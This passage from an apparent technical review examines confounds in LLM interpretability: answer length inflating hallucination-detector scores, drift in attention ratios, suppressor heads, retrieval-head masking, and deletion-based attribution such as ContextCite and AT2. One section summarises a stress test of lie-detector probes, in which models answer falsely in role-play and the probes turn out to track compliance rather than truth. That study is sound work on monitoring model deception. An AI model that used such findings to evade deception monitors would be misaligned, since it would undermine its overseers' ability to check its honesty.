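
They also used length itself as a detector, averaging the lengths of several answers the model gave to the same question. On Mistral this reached an AUROC of 0.713, ahead of every method they tested except semantic entropy (0.732), which measures how much the meaning varies between sampled answers. On Llama it reached 0.721, compared with 0.784 for the best method, so length doesn't explain everything there.

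The labels are part of the problem. Many studies count an answer as correct if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, is above 0.3. Among the Mistral answers that Janiak and colleagues examined, those longer than 100 tokens consistently fell below this threshold, whether or not they were right. Any detector that responds to length will therefore score well against such labels.

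Repeating the sentences of each answer four times, which adds no false claims, raised AUROC on one dataset from 0.852 to 0.964. Replacing the overlap score with another language model's judgement lowered the AUROC of one hidden-state method on that dataset from 0.925 to 0.678.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Attention features can pick up length even when the heads ignore the content. In a left-to-right model, token $i$ has $i$ tokens available, so a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each of them, including token $i$ itself, a weight of $1/i$. Averaged over a text of $n$ tokens, a token's attention to itself is

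$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i} \approx \frac{\ln n + 0.58}{n}$$

If each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token, the average attention weight from a token to itself is 0.29 in a 10-token sequence and 0.05 in a 100-token sequence. LLM-Check, a hallucination detector, uses these weights, so its score can depend on length even if attention is unrelated to truth.

Simple corrections for length may not work. One feature that Dahlem and colleagues computed from GPT-2's attention had a correlation of 0.78 with length. After they divided it by the square root of the length, the correlation was −0.61.

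They therefore measure length-controlled AUROC. They sort the answers by length into bins with equal numbers of answers. They use the smallest number of bins for which the score and length are almost uncorrelated within each bin, with at least 25 pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer per bin. Within each bin they fit a straight line that predicts the score from length, and subtract the prediction. Then they compute the AUROC of what remains in each bin $b$ and average over the bins:

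$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{LC} = \sum_b w_b\,\mathrm{AUROC}_b, \qquad w_b = \frac{n^+_b n^-_b}{\sum_{b'} n^+_{b'} n^-_{b'}}$$

Here $n^+_b$ and $n^-_b$ are the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers in the bin, so each bin's weight is proportional to the number of pairs it contains.

Suppose a dataset has 100 short answers, of which 10 are hallucinated, and 100 long answers, of which 90 are. A detector that only distinguishes long answers from short ones would have an ordinary AUROC of 0.90, because 8,100 of the 10,000 pairs consist of a long hallucinated answer and a short correct one. With one bin for each length, its length-controlled AUROC would be 0.5, but that figure uses only the 1,800 pairs that fall within a bin.

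Controlling for length lowered the scores in this study by up to 0.28. The score for conductance, which measures how well a head's attention connects the different parts of a text, fell by 0.13 on HaluEval in the small model Pythia-160M. The score for hidden-state features fell by about 0.09, and the score for the entropy of the output probabilities barely changed. The main attention features still had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.84, which Dahlem and colleagues take as evidence that these features contain information beyond length.

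That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. On HaluEval, only a few percent of the answers in the shortest quarter are hallucinated, compared with about 99% in the longest, so the controlled score depends mostly on a limited set of mid-length answers. Dahlem and colleagues also use the labels to decide whether a high or a low value of a feature counts as a warning, so even a useless feature would usually score slightly above 0.5. The signal is strongest on HaluEval, where length is the biggest problem, while most scores on TruthfulQA are close to chance.

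Hallucinated answers have lower conductance than correct ones on HaluEval and slightly higher conductance on MedHallu. Dahlem and colleagues explain this by two kinds of failure, with attention too concentrated in one dataset and too diffuse in the other. However, length could produce the same reversal if the control did not fully remove its effect, because hallucinated answers are longer than correct ones on HaluEval and somewhat shorter on MedHallu.

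### Drift in the lookback ratio

The lookback ratio, which compares a head's average attention per token on the context with its average on the text written so far, also depends on length. Suppose a head puts a share $c$ of its attention on a context of $N$ tokens and the rest on $m$ generated tokens. The formula that Chuang and colleagues use then becomes

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{c/N}{c/N + (1-c)/m} = \frac{cm}{cm + (1-c)N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\mathrm{LR}}{1-\mathrm{LR}} = \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{m}{N}$$

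With 80% of attention always on a context of 100 tokens, the ratio rises steadily as the answer grows:

| Generated tokens | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.80 |

The head divides its attention in the same way throughout. The drift can also hide a real change in that division. If the share of attention on the context fell from 80% after 10 tokens to 50% after 100, the ratio would still rise from 0.29 to 0.50.

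Averaging per token makes sense for a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, because it removes the effect of answer length. The head's lookback ratio stays at 0.5, whereas its plain share of attention on the context would fall from 0.91 to 0.50 as the answer grew from 10 to 100 tokens. But averaging adds a length effect when a head divides its attention between context and answer in fixed proportions. Many heads put a large, fairly stable share of their attention on the first token, which presumably belongs to the context, so their ratios should behave more like those of a head with fixed proportions.

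A linear probe that receives 1,024 of these ratios can therefore probably estimate how long the answer so far is relative to the context. That would help it predict errors whenever they cluster late in answers, as hallucinated objects do in image captions. For heads with a fixed split, the probe would learn to associate a high ratio with errors, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models hallucinate when they stop attending to the source.

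A logistic regression given only $m$ and $N$ would show how well these two numbers predict the label. The lookback probe's AUROC among windows at similar positions, in answers to contexts of similar length, would then show what attention adds. If that AUROC stayed near 0.66, the value the probe reached on a new task, position would not explain the probe's performance.

### Sentence length in Sentinel

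Sentinel's features could contain a similar length effect, since a head that attends evenly to all tokens gives longer sentences a larger share of its attention. This follows from Zhang and colleagues' formula rather than from their experiments.

The effect would matter only if answer-bearing sentences tend to be longer. The labelling makes this likely, because a longer sentence has more room to contain the answer. Suppose a long passage has equal numbers of sentences with 10, 20 and 30 tokens, and the answer is equally likely to be at any token. The answer-bearing sentence then has 30 tokens half the time and 10 tokens only a sixth of the time. Ranking sentences by length alone would give an AUROC of about 0.61.

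Shuffling the sentences of each training passage doesn't control for length, because it changes only the order of the sentences. The test with swapped questions rules out length as the main reason Sentinel works, but length could still determine which sentence ranks higher when two are about equally relevant.

Dividing by the number of tokens wouldn't fully solve the problem. If a head attends to a single word in each sentence, such as a year, the sum is the same for short and long sentences, but the average halves when the sentence length doubles. As with the lookback ratio, each way of normalising suits one kind of head.

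Splitting documents could add another length effect. The current version of Sentinel splits a document only if it exceeds the model's input limit, which is 32,768 tokens for the 0.5B model, and it does not adjust scores when the last segment is shorter. If attention were spread evenly, a 20-token sentence would get 2% of the attention in a 1,000-token segment but about 0.06% in a full one. Scores from the two segments are therefore not strictly comparable, although Sentinel ranks them together.

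To determine how much length contributes, researchers could pair each answer-bearing sentence with another sentence from the same passage that has the same number of tokens, and measure how often the probe ranks the answer-bearing one higher. If that rate were close to the AUROC on ordinary pairs, length would contribute little. The test would need no new labels, since the existing datasets mark the answers.

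### Probes that learn a related concept

Length and position are easy to measure, but other correlates that can also produce high accuracy are harder to notice. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained ordinary probes to detect objects such as horses in the internal signals of an image network. They then collected images without a horse that the probe had classified as containing one, and trained a new probe with these images as its positive examples.

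The new probes were trained on images that did not contain the object they were supposed to detect, yet they classified 74% of test images correctly on average over 148 objects. The ordinary probes averaged 81%, and chance was 50%. The new probes did get some information about the object indirectly, because the ordinary probes were used to select their training images. Even so, an accuracy of 81% is weak evidence that a probe has learned the intended concept.

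In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found a more serious version of this in probes on hidden states. These probes are meant to detect when a language model makes a false statement that contradicts what it would normally say. The researchers asked three models questions such as whether the Earth is round. The models answered truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely in a role such as a committed flat-earther.

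In that setting, the prompt alone reveals whether an answer is true. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same role-play prompt. Two further tests reversed the usual relation between truth and another property:

- For likelihood, the prompt contained examples with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, which made the false answer more likely than the true one.
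- For compliance, the prompt asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this instruction and the false answer, "[11]", followed it.

The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the last row.

| What the probe was trained on | Role-play, different prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Likelihood reversed | Compliance reversed |
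|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.032 is far below the chance level of 0.5. The probe almost always ranks the compliant answer above the non-compliant one, so it detects compliance nearly perfectly, but this test requires the opposite ranking. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on this test, and the exception also ranked false answers above true ones in the role-play with different prompts.

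The probable cause is that a model's true answers usually also follow its instructions. When truth and compliance go together in every training example, a probe can fit the labels by detecting either one. A test set with the same pattern can't show which one the probe has learned.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to match positive and negative examples on length, position or prompt, but this removes only the differences that researchers match. The fourth probe in the table was trained on 129,776 true and false answers to the same prompts, and its result barely changed when the role-play prompts were made identical. It still did worst on compliance. In its training data, a true answer repeats information from the prompt and a false answer contradicts it, so truth and compliance may well have coincided.

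Matching answers by length also requires examples of both labels at each length, which HaluEval mostly lacks among its shortest and longest answers. A matched subset would leave out most of the dataset and might not be representative of it.

When there is too little data to match examples on a confounder, researchers can condition on it by comparing examples within groups, as length-controlled AUROC does, or by modelling its effect separately, as HaloProbe does. Either way, they have to know about the confounder and measure it. In the image captions, conditioning on position alone gave a different result from conditioning on both position and repetition.

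Conditioning can also remove a real effect. Suppose a model makes more mistakes as its answer gets longer because it draws less on the source. Attention would then partly explain the late mistakes, but comparing statements at the same position would hide this. The comparison would show only whether attention predicts errors beyond what position predicts.

Contrast sets are test cases in which the label and a suspected cue point in opposite directions, such as the true answer in the wrong brackets. For Sentinel, one could pair a short sentence that contains the answer with a long one that doesn't. Contrast sets are easy to build, but failing them is more informative than passing them. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect when likelihood or compliance was reversed, and also when a character privately held a false belief, but it scored 0.171 when both role-play answers followed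 the same prompt. Something else must have caused that failure, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounders probably remain.

Their own probe passes all of these tests, partly because its training data include questions with instructions to answer wrongly. In those questions, as in the tests, truth conflicts with both compliance and likelihood. The role-play result is better evidence because its prompts are quite different from the training data. But the false answers are still the compliant and likely ones, so the result doesn't show how the probe would perform with a new confounder.

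Another option is to add a "not applicable" class. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) probed the hidden states of vision-language models for facts about diagrams, such as the colour of the node marked A. In pilot experiments, probes on some parts of the image were almost perfectly accurate because they detected whatever colour was there, whether or not it belonged to node A. They added an equal number of diagrams in which the node or link in question didn't exist, and trained the probe to label these as not applicable. This solved the problem in their experiments.

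This remedy works against probes whose predictions don't depend on what the question is about. It doesn't help with a cue that is present only when the target is present, for example if node A always stood next to a node of the same colour.

For text, the equivalent would be passages that don't contain the answer, with every sentence labelled negative. A probe that gave sentences high scores just for containing dates would then be wrong more often. But because each head's shares add up to 1, Sentinel's probe could only learn to favour different sentences, not to lower a passage's average weighted sum when the answer is missing.

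## What the probe's weights say about individual heads

Even if a linear probe passes the checks for memorisation and confounders, we don't know which heads its signal comes from. Ranking the heads by their learned coefficients isn't enough to conclude that the top one finds the answer.

A probe's coefficient doesn't measure the relevance of one head alone, because the probe fits the coefficients for all the features together. Each coefficient gives the change in the probe's sum when one head's feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. A head can get a large coefficient even if its attention has nothing to do with the label. The size of a coefficient also depends on the feature's scale. If one head's feature varies between 0 and 0.1 and another's between 0 and 1, the first needs a coefficient ten times as large to change the sum by the same amount across its range.

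### A head that only cancels noise

Suppose head A gives extra attention to answer-bearing sentences but also to long ones, while head B responds only to length. Four kinds of sentence are equally common:

| Sentence | Head A | Head B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with the answer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Long, with the answer | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Short, without it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Long, without it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

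Head A alone has an AUROC of 0.75, because it ranks a long sentence without the answer above a short one with it. Head B alone performs at chance. Subtracting B's feature from A's separates the two classes perfectly, so the best probe gives B a coefficient as large as A's, with the opposite sign. B treats sentences with and without the answer alike, so its coefficient does not show that it attends to irrelevant sentences.

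B is a suppressor, which *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes as a feature that helps a model predict the label despite having no statistical association with it. Leaving B out of the probe would not expose the mistake, because the AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.75 and B would look important. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists popular importance measures with the same flaw, including permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values among the examples and records the loss in accuracy.

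The problem is well known in neuroimaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two channels of a brain recording. The first contains the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the second contains only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first.

In their second example, the channel without signal has a positive coefficient. The two classes differ by 3 units on average in channel 1 and not at all in channel 2, but the noise in the two channels tends to move in opposite directions, so adding channel 2 cancels part of the noise in channel 1. The best decoder is $x_1 + 2x_2$, which reduces the variance of the noise from 1.02 to 0.42 and raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92. Channel 2 gets twice the coefficient of channel 1 although its correlation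 with the label is only 0.04, so a surgeon who used such coefficients to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

### From coefficients to patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A forward model describes how a signal $s$ appears in the features, and a backward model recovers the signal from them:

$$x = p\,s + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{s} = w^\top x$$

The vector $p$ is the pattern, with one entry per feature, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A probe is a backward model, so its coefficients $w$ depend on the noise as well as on the pattern. When two classes have means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and the same noise covariance $\Sigma$, the best coefficients are

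$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Ranking heads by coefficient would be reasonable if the noise were independent and equally strong in every feature, because the coefficients would then be proportional to the difference in means. Attention features probably don't meet this condition, since sentence length, position and punctuation can affect many heads at once.

For linear probes, Haufe and colleagues give a way to convert the coefficients into a pattern:

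$$p = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^\top x)}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the features, including the part due to the signal. Each entry of $p$ is the covariance between one head's feature and the probe's output, divided by the variance of the output. In the table, A − B is correlated with A but not with B, so the pattern is 1 for A and 0 for B. In the second neuroimaging example, the entry for channel 2 is also 0.

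*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that, with yes-or-no labels, a pattern fitted directly to the labels is the difference between the class means. For Sentinel, this would be a head's average share on answer-bearing sentences minus its average share on other sentences. The calculation needs no probe, and one head's value doesn't depend on which other heads are included.

Studies of hidden states have begun to use patterns instead of coefficients. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* builds the directions for its interventions from class means, because its probes' coefficients point in different directions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) moves gradually from a probe's coefficients to the difference of means, and its results on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, improve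 steadily as it does so.

Using a pattern avoids crediting a head with a signal it lacks, but a pattern is still only a correlation, so it can't separate relevance from a confounder such as sentence length or show that the model depends on the head.

### Heads that duplicate each other

Coefficients are also unreliable when several heads carry the same information. Suppose two heads have identical features and their coefficients must add up to 4. Every split gives the same predictions, so the split depends on the penalty on large coefficients.

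An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the coefficients, so it spreads weight evenly across heads with identical features. If the coefficients of two such heads must total 4, the penalty is 8 for 2 and 2, but 16 for 4 and 0. With ten identical heads, each would get 0.4. A single head with a coefficient of 1 would then rank above each of the ten, although together they contribute four times as much for the same change in the features.

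An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, so it is the same for coefficients of 2 and 2 as for 4 and 0. When two heads are nearly identical, small chance differences in the training sample can give one head the whole coefficient and leave the other at zero. Training on another sample might have reversed this, so the result doesn't locate the signal as precisely as it appears to.

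Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, measured this instability for neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward networks. To test Gao and colleagues' claim that a tiny fraction of neurons both predicts and controls hallucination, they had Gemma 3 4B answer each question ten times and kept the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They then trained an L1 probe on 348,160 neurons and selected every neuron with a non-zero coefficient.

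| Dataset | Neurons selected | AUROC | Selected neurons with a close substitute | Overlap between resampled fits | Selected neurons that also rank high under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 0.820 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

A close substitute is an unselected neuron whose correlation with the selected one exceeds 0.7 in absolute value. The overlap is the number of neurons that two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. With an overlap of 0.47, two selections of ten neurons share about six. The last column counts how many of the selected neurons still rank at the top when an L2 penalty replaces the L1 penalty.

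The probes' predictions are much more stable across datasets than the sets of neurons they select. The probes trained on NQ-Open and BioASQ have no selected neurons in common, yet the NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. Many neurons must carry related information, and each fit selects a few of them.

Cavus and colleagues also silenced the nine neurons from one TriviaQA fit, which lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop is specific to the selected neurons. Doubling the selected neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, so they did not act as a simple control for hallucination. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a real causal effect, but their significance test compares silencing these neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with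 silencing random ones.

Probes on attention have hundreds of features rather than hundreds of thousands, and Sentinel's probe uses an L2 penalty, so its coefficients are probably more stable than those of the larger probes. Many of its heads can still substitute for one another, since 14 selected heads rank sentences almost as well as all 336. Refitting the probe on resampled questions would show how much the coefficients vary, without running the language model again.

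### Sentinel's coefficients

Zhang and colleagues set all the negative coefficients of their probe to zero, without retraining, and the reader's average score fell from 35.87 to 34.71. The score fell on eleven of the twelve tasks and stayed the same on the other. On questions about long stories it fell from 22.73 to 17.03, which was about two fifths of the total loss.

This experiment changes the readout but not the language model, so it can't show that the heads with negative coefficients interfere with the model's search for the answer. If those heads were suppressors, removing them would cause the same loss, as removing head B does in the example above.

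The loss is also hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between probes. When Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on 1,000 questions instead of 3,000 and kept its negative coefficients, the average was 34.62. That probe also did worse on eleven of the twelve tasks. With only 500 questions, the average was 35.17, so the amount of data doesn't explain the differences. A probe retrained with only positive coefficients would be a fairer comparison, because the remaining coefficients could adjust.

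The second finding is that five of the 14 heads with the largest positive coefficients are also among the model's top 14 retrieval heads, which copy text from the context into the answer. Two random sets of 14 heads out of 336 would share about 0.6 heads on average, so the overlap is well above chance. It suggests that the probe relies partly on heads that copy text.

The third finding describes where some heads with strongly negative coefficients attend, averaged over 100 HotpotQA questions:

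| Layer and head | Coefficient | Attention sinks | Question | Supporting sentences | Rest of the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 1 | −13.16 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 3, 10 | −10.22 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 21, 9 | −9.95 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 14, 5 | −9.47 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 9, 11 | −8.15 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

These facts about the model's attention don't explain the coefficients. Sentinel's features leave out attention to sinks and to the question, so the probe can't give a head a lower weight for attending to them. For head 9 of layer 21, the feature describes only how the remaining 1% or so of the attention is divided among the sentences. That division may follow sentence length or position, in which case the head would be a suppressor. Comparing each head's average share on positive and negative sentences would test this.

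The negative coefficients also don't mean that these heads avoid the evidence. Head 5 of layer 14 gives the supporting sentences roughly a third of its attention to the passage. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much of the passage those sentences make up, so it's unclear whether this is more than an even spread would give.

A head can even matter to the probe when it hardly matters to the model. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, treat attention sinks as a sign that some heads may be inactive. Head 11 of layer 9 puts 96% of its attention on sinks and may add very little to the hidden states, but the probe still takes as input how the head divides the remaining 4%.

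### Masking heads in the model

Researchers have to switch a head off to find out whether a model depends on it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified heads using a score that needs no probe, then switched them off. To test the model, they put a sentence, the needle, into a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. One needle was about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco.

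While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the token belongs to the needle and the head's largest attention weight is on that same token in the needle. If $g_h$ is the set of needle tokens that head $h$ copies in this way and $k$ is the set of all tokens in the needle, then

$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu, Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. They call a head a retrieval head if its average exceeds 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads meet that threshold, and between 45% and 73% never copy any of the needle.

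They then masked heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B. Its accuracy on the needle test was 63.6% with the top 20 retrieval heads masked, compared with 94.7% with 20 random heads masked. With the retrieval heads masked, the model still wrote fluently, but it recommended going to the beach instead of giving the needle's answer, which was to eat a sandwich in the park.

The comparison with random heads matters because masking any heads can harm a model. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on three other tasks, masking 100 heads each time:

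| Task | No heads masked | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about recent news (F1) | about 56 | 32.3 | about 56 |
| School maths with written reasoning (% correct) | 45.1 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| Exam questions with written reasoning (% correct) | 43.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |

On the news questions, masking retrieval heads lowers accuracy but masking random heads does not. On school maths, random masking cuts accuracy by more than half, and on the exam questions it accounts for most of the loss. When Mistral answered the exam questions without written reasoning, its accuracy stayed between 54% and 57% whichever heads were masked. This fits the idea that retrieval heads matter when the answer depends on text in the context, including the model's own earlier steps.

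Random heads are a fairly weak control, since many of them may be inactive on the task. Heads from the same layers with outputs of similar size would be a better control. Masking removes everything a head does, so these results show that the model depends on the retrieval heads as a group but don't isolate the effect of copying. Head indices carry over only between related models. The scores correlate at 0.84 to 0.91 between a model and its further-trained versions, but at about zero between model families, as with the lookback ratios.

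The copying score can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* points out. If the passage says that the bridge "opened in 1932" and the model writes "in the early thirties", the score may not count the head that supplied the date. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) developed a score for such cases in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*.

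*Causal Head Gating* (2025) learns a gate for every head and classifies the head as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant by its effect on the model's performance, without looking for a particular behaviour. The "interfering" label therefore comes from changing the model's computation, whereas a negative probe coefficient only seems to show that a head interferes.

### Heads that find evidence

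Later work has looked for heads that attend to the right documents, whether or not they copy from them. In *Expert Heads*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 5,000 HotpotQA questions, each with two documents that contain the evidence and eight that don't. They placed the two evidence documents at nine positions among the others. They counted a head as an expert only if, at every position, it usually gave both evidence documents more attention per token than any of the others, and its attention to them was among the strongest. This rules out heads that simply favour the beginning or end of the text.

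Five such heads are enough to rank documents well. When documents were ranked by these heads' attention from the generated answer in Llama 3 8B, the right HotpotQA documents filled 90.7% of the top two places. The best separate retrieval model scored 75.2%, and Llama scored 66.3% when asked to write out a ranking. However, the heads were selected using HotpotQA's training questions, and their lead nearly disappears on another dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where they scored 77.3% and the best retrieval model scored 77.1%. Expert heads chosen by their attention from the question scored 73.5% there.

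*QRAE* (2026) also finds a few heads that respond strongly to evidence in each of four models built for research tasks, though their locations differ between models. Averaging over all heads can hide such a signal. In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) tested models on questions where one record points to another that holds the answer. Attention pooled over heads missed the chain of records, while individual heads chosen on separate examples recovered most of it.

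*Expert Heads* reports that these heads attend more strongly to the evidence when the model answers correctly, and describes them as a mechanism for integrating evidence. But easy questions could produce both strong attention to the evidence and correct answers. The paper's ablations don't show whether the heads contribute to the answers, because they change only which heads are used to compute the ranking, not the model itself.

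Sentinel lacks the masking experiment that Wu, Wang and colleagues ran on retrieval heads. The test would be to mask the 14 heads with the largest positive coefficients while the 0.5B model itself answers questions, then mask 14 comparable heads from the same layers instead. If both masks harmed the answers equally, the coefficients would still be useful for selecting sentences, but they would not identify heads on which the model's answers especially depend.

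## Removing text from the prompt

A direct way to test whether a model used a sentence is to delete it from the prompt and see whether the answer becomes less likely. This test doesn't change the model's parameters or attention heads, and it needs no human labels.

### Containing the answer and being used

A sentence can contain the answer without the model using that sentence. The model may have memorised the answer in training or may rely on another sentence with the same information. Another passage may also lead it to a wrong answer.

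In *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Oh and Thorne (2023) tested how misleading passages affect FiD, an earlier question-answering model. They started with questions that FiD answered correctly from one passage containing the answer. Adding a passage that shared many words with the question but lacked the answer changed FiD's output in 8.3% of cases, and adding four such passages changed it in 15.9%. Adding four random passages changed it in only 2.0%.

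In a second experiment, Oh and Thorne added search results one at a time. FiD answered 52.5% of the questions correctly with all 100 passages, but it answered 62.3% correctly at one or more of the 100 steps. This gap overstates the harm from added passages, because each question had 100 chances to count towards the 62.3%. Also, when they inspected 100 cases in which a passage seemed to make a correct answer wrong, 51 were problems with the dataset, such as correct answers marked wrong because they were worded differently.

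Attention was a poor guide to which passages caused errors. In 1,091 cases where a passage turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the passage with the most attention was helpful 40.6% of the time and harmful 26.3% of the time. But the wrong answer appeared in a harmful passage in 67.7% of cases and in a helpful passage in 13.6%. Labels that mark where the correct answer appears would have missed most of the passages that caused these errors.

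Sentinel's training filter doesn't solve this problem, since it shows that the passage as a whole mattered but not which sentence did. Sentinel also probes one model and gives the selected sentences to another. The two can differ in what they need from a text, as Zhang and colleagues' results with two readers suggest. These are the scores on English multi-document questions:

| Text given to the reader | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
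|---|---|---|
| None | 19.53 | 31.50 |
| Sentences chosen by the probe on the 0.5B model | 46.12 | 60.42 |
| Whole document | 45.97 | 64.82 |

DeepSeek answers more questions than Qwen without any text, so it probably needs some of the sentences less. It also loses 4.4 points when it gets only the probe's selection, while Qwen loses nothing, so DeepSeek apparently benefits from text the selection leaves out. Whether a sentence is used therefore depends on the model, and a test on the 0.5B model can't show which sentences DeepSeek or Qwen uses.

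### Measuring the effect of a deletion

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of attribution in *ContextCite*. Corroborative attribution, the kind Sentinel's labels provide, finds text that supports a statement. Contributive attribution finds text that caused the model to write it. If a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 but the model misreads it and writes 1923, a corroborative method finds nothing because no sentence supports the statement, while a contributive method should find the misread sentence.

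The simplest contributive method is leave-one-out. It keeps the model's original answer $Y$ fixed and measures how much less likely that answer becomes when sentence $s$ is missing from the input $X$:

$$\Delta_s = \log p(Y\mid X) - \log p(Y\mid X \text{ without } s)$$

This takes one pass through the model for every sentence. It also shows nothing about what happens when several sentences disappear together. ContextCite therefore deletes random subsets. Let $v_s$ be 1 if sentence $s$ remains and 0 if it is missing, and let $f(v)$ be the probability of the original answer given the remaining text. ContextCite then fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that approximates how the language model responds to deletions:

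$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_s w_s v_s$$

The left side is the logit of the probability, which suits a linear formula better than the probability itself because it can take any value. Each weight $w_s$ is the score of one sentence. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so an L1 penalty sets most weights to zero. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. But the weights apply only to that text and answer, so every new answer needs its own set of deletions.

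### AT2

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this computation with AT2 (Attribution with Attention), a method that predicts the weights from attention. They observed that some heads are much more informative than others. When Phi-3.5-mini listed the lengths of a kicker's three field goals, head 4 of layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the match report, while head 22 of layer 6 attended to seemingly unrelated words.

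AT2 gives each head one learned coefficient. For a source $s$, which can be a token, a sentence or a longer passage, it adds up each head's attention to the tokens of $s$ and averages over the tokens of the answer:

$$a_s^{\ell h} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j\in Y}\sum_{t\in s}\alpha^{\ell h}_{jt}, \qquad \tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_s^{\ell h}$$

Here $\alpha^{\ell h}_{jt}$ is the weight from answer token $j$ to source token $t$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's coefficient. The score $\tau_s$ replaces the weight $w_s$ in the surrogate. The same coefficients apply to every text and answer, so scoring a new answer requires no deletions.

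This is nearly the same linear form as Sentinel's probe, but the two differ in what goes into it and what it learns to predict:

| | Sentinel | AT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention comes from | the last token of the prompt | the tokens of the answer |
| Feature | share of the head's attention to the passage | the head's attention, without dividing by a total |
| Training target | sentences that contain the answer | effects of random deletions |
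| Model that writes the answer | a different one | the one whose attention it reads |

To train AT2, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and made 32 random deletions in each, removing every token of the text with probability 1/2. They did this by blocking attention to the removed tokens in every layer and head, so the remaining tokens kept their positions. For each example, the surrogate predicts the effect of deletion $v$ by adding up the scores of what remains. The loss is the negative Pearson correlation $r$ between these predictions and the logits of the measured probabilities:

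$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,r\left(\Big\{\sum_s v^{(j)}_s\tau_s\Big\}_{j=1}^{32},\ \Big\{\log\frac{f(v^{(j)})}{1-f(v^{(j)})}\Big\}_{j=1}^{32}\right)$$

Training minimizes the average of this loss over the examples. All coefficients start out equal, which is the same as averaging attention over heads, so any improvement over that baseline comes from learning to predict deletions.

Doubling all the predictions for an example doesn't change the correlation. The loss therefore rewards getting the relative effects right within each example, and a score of 2 may mean different things for different answers. Like Sentinel's scores, AT2's are suited to ranking the sentences of one text but not to deciding whether the model used any of them.

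### How well AT2 predicts deletions

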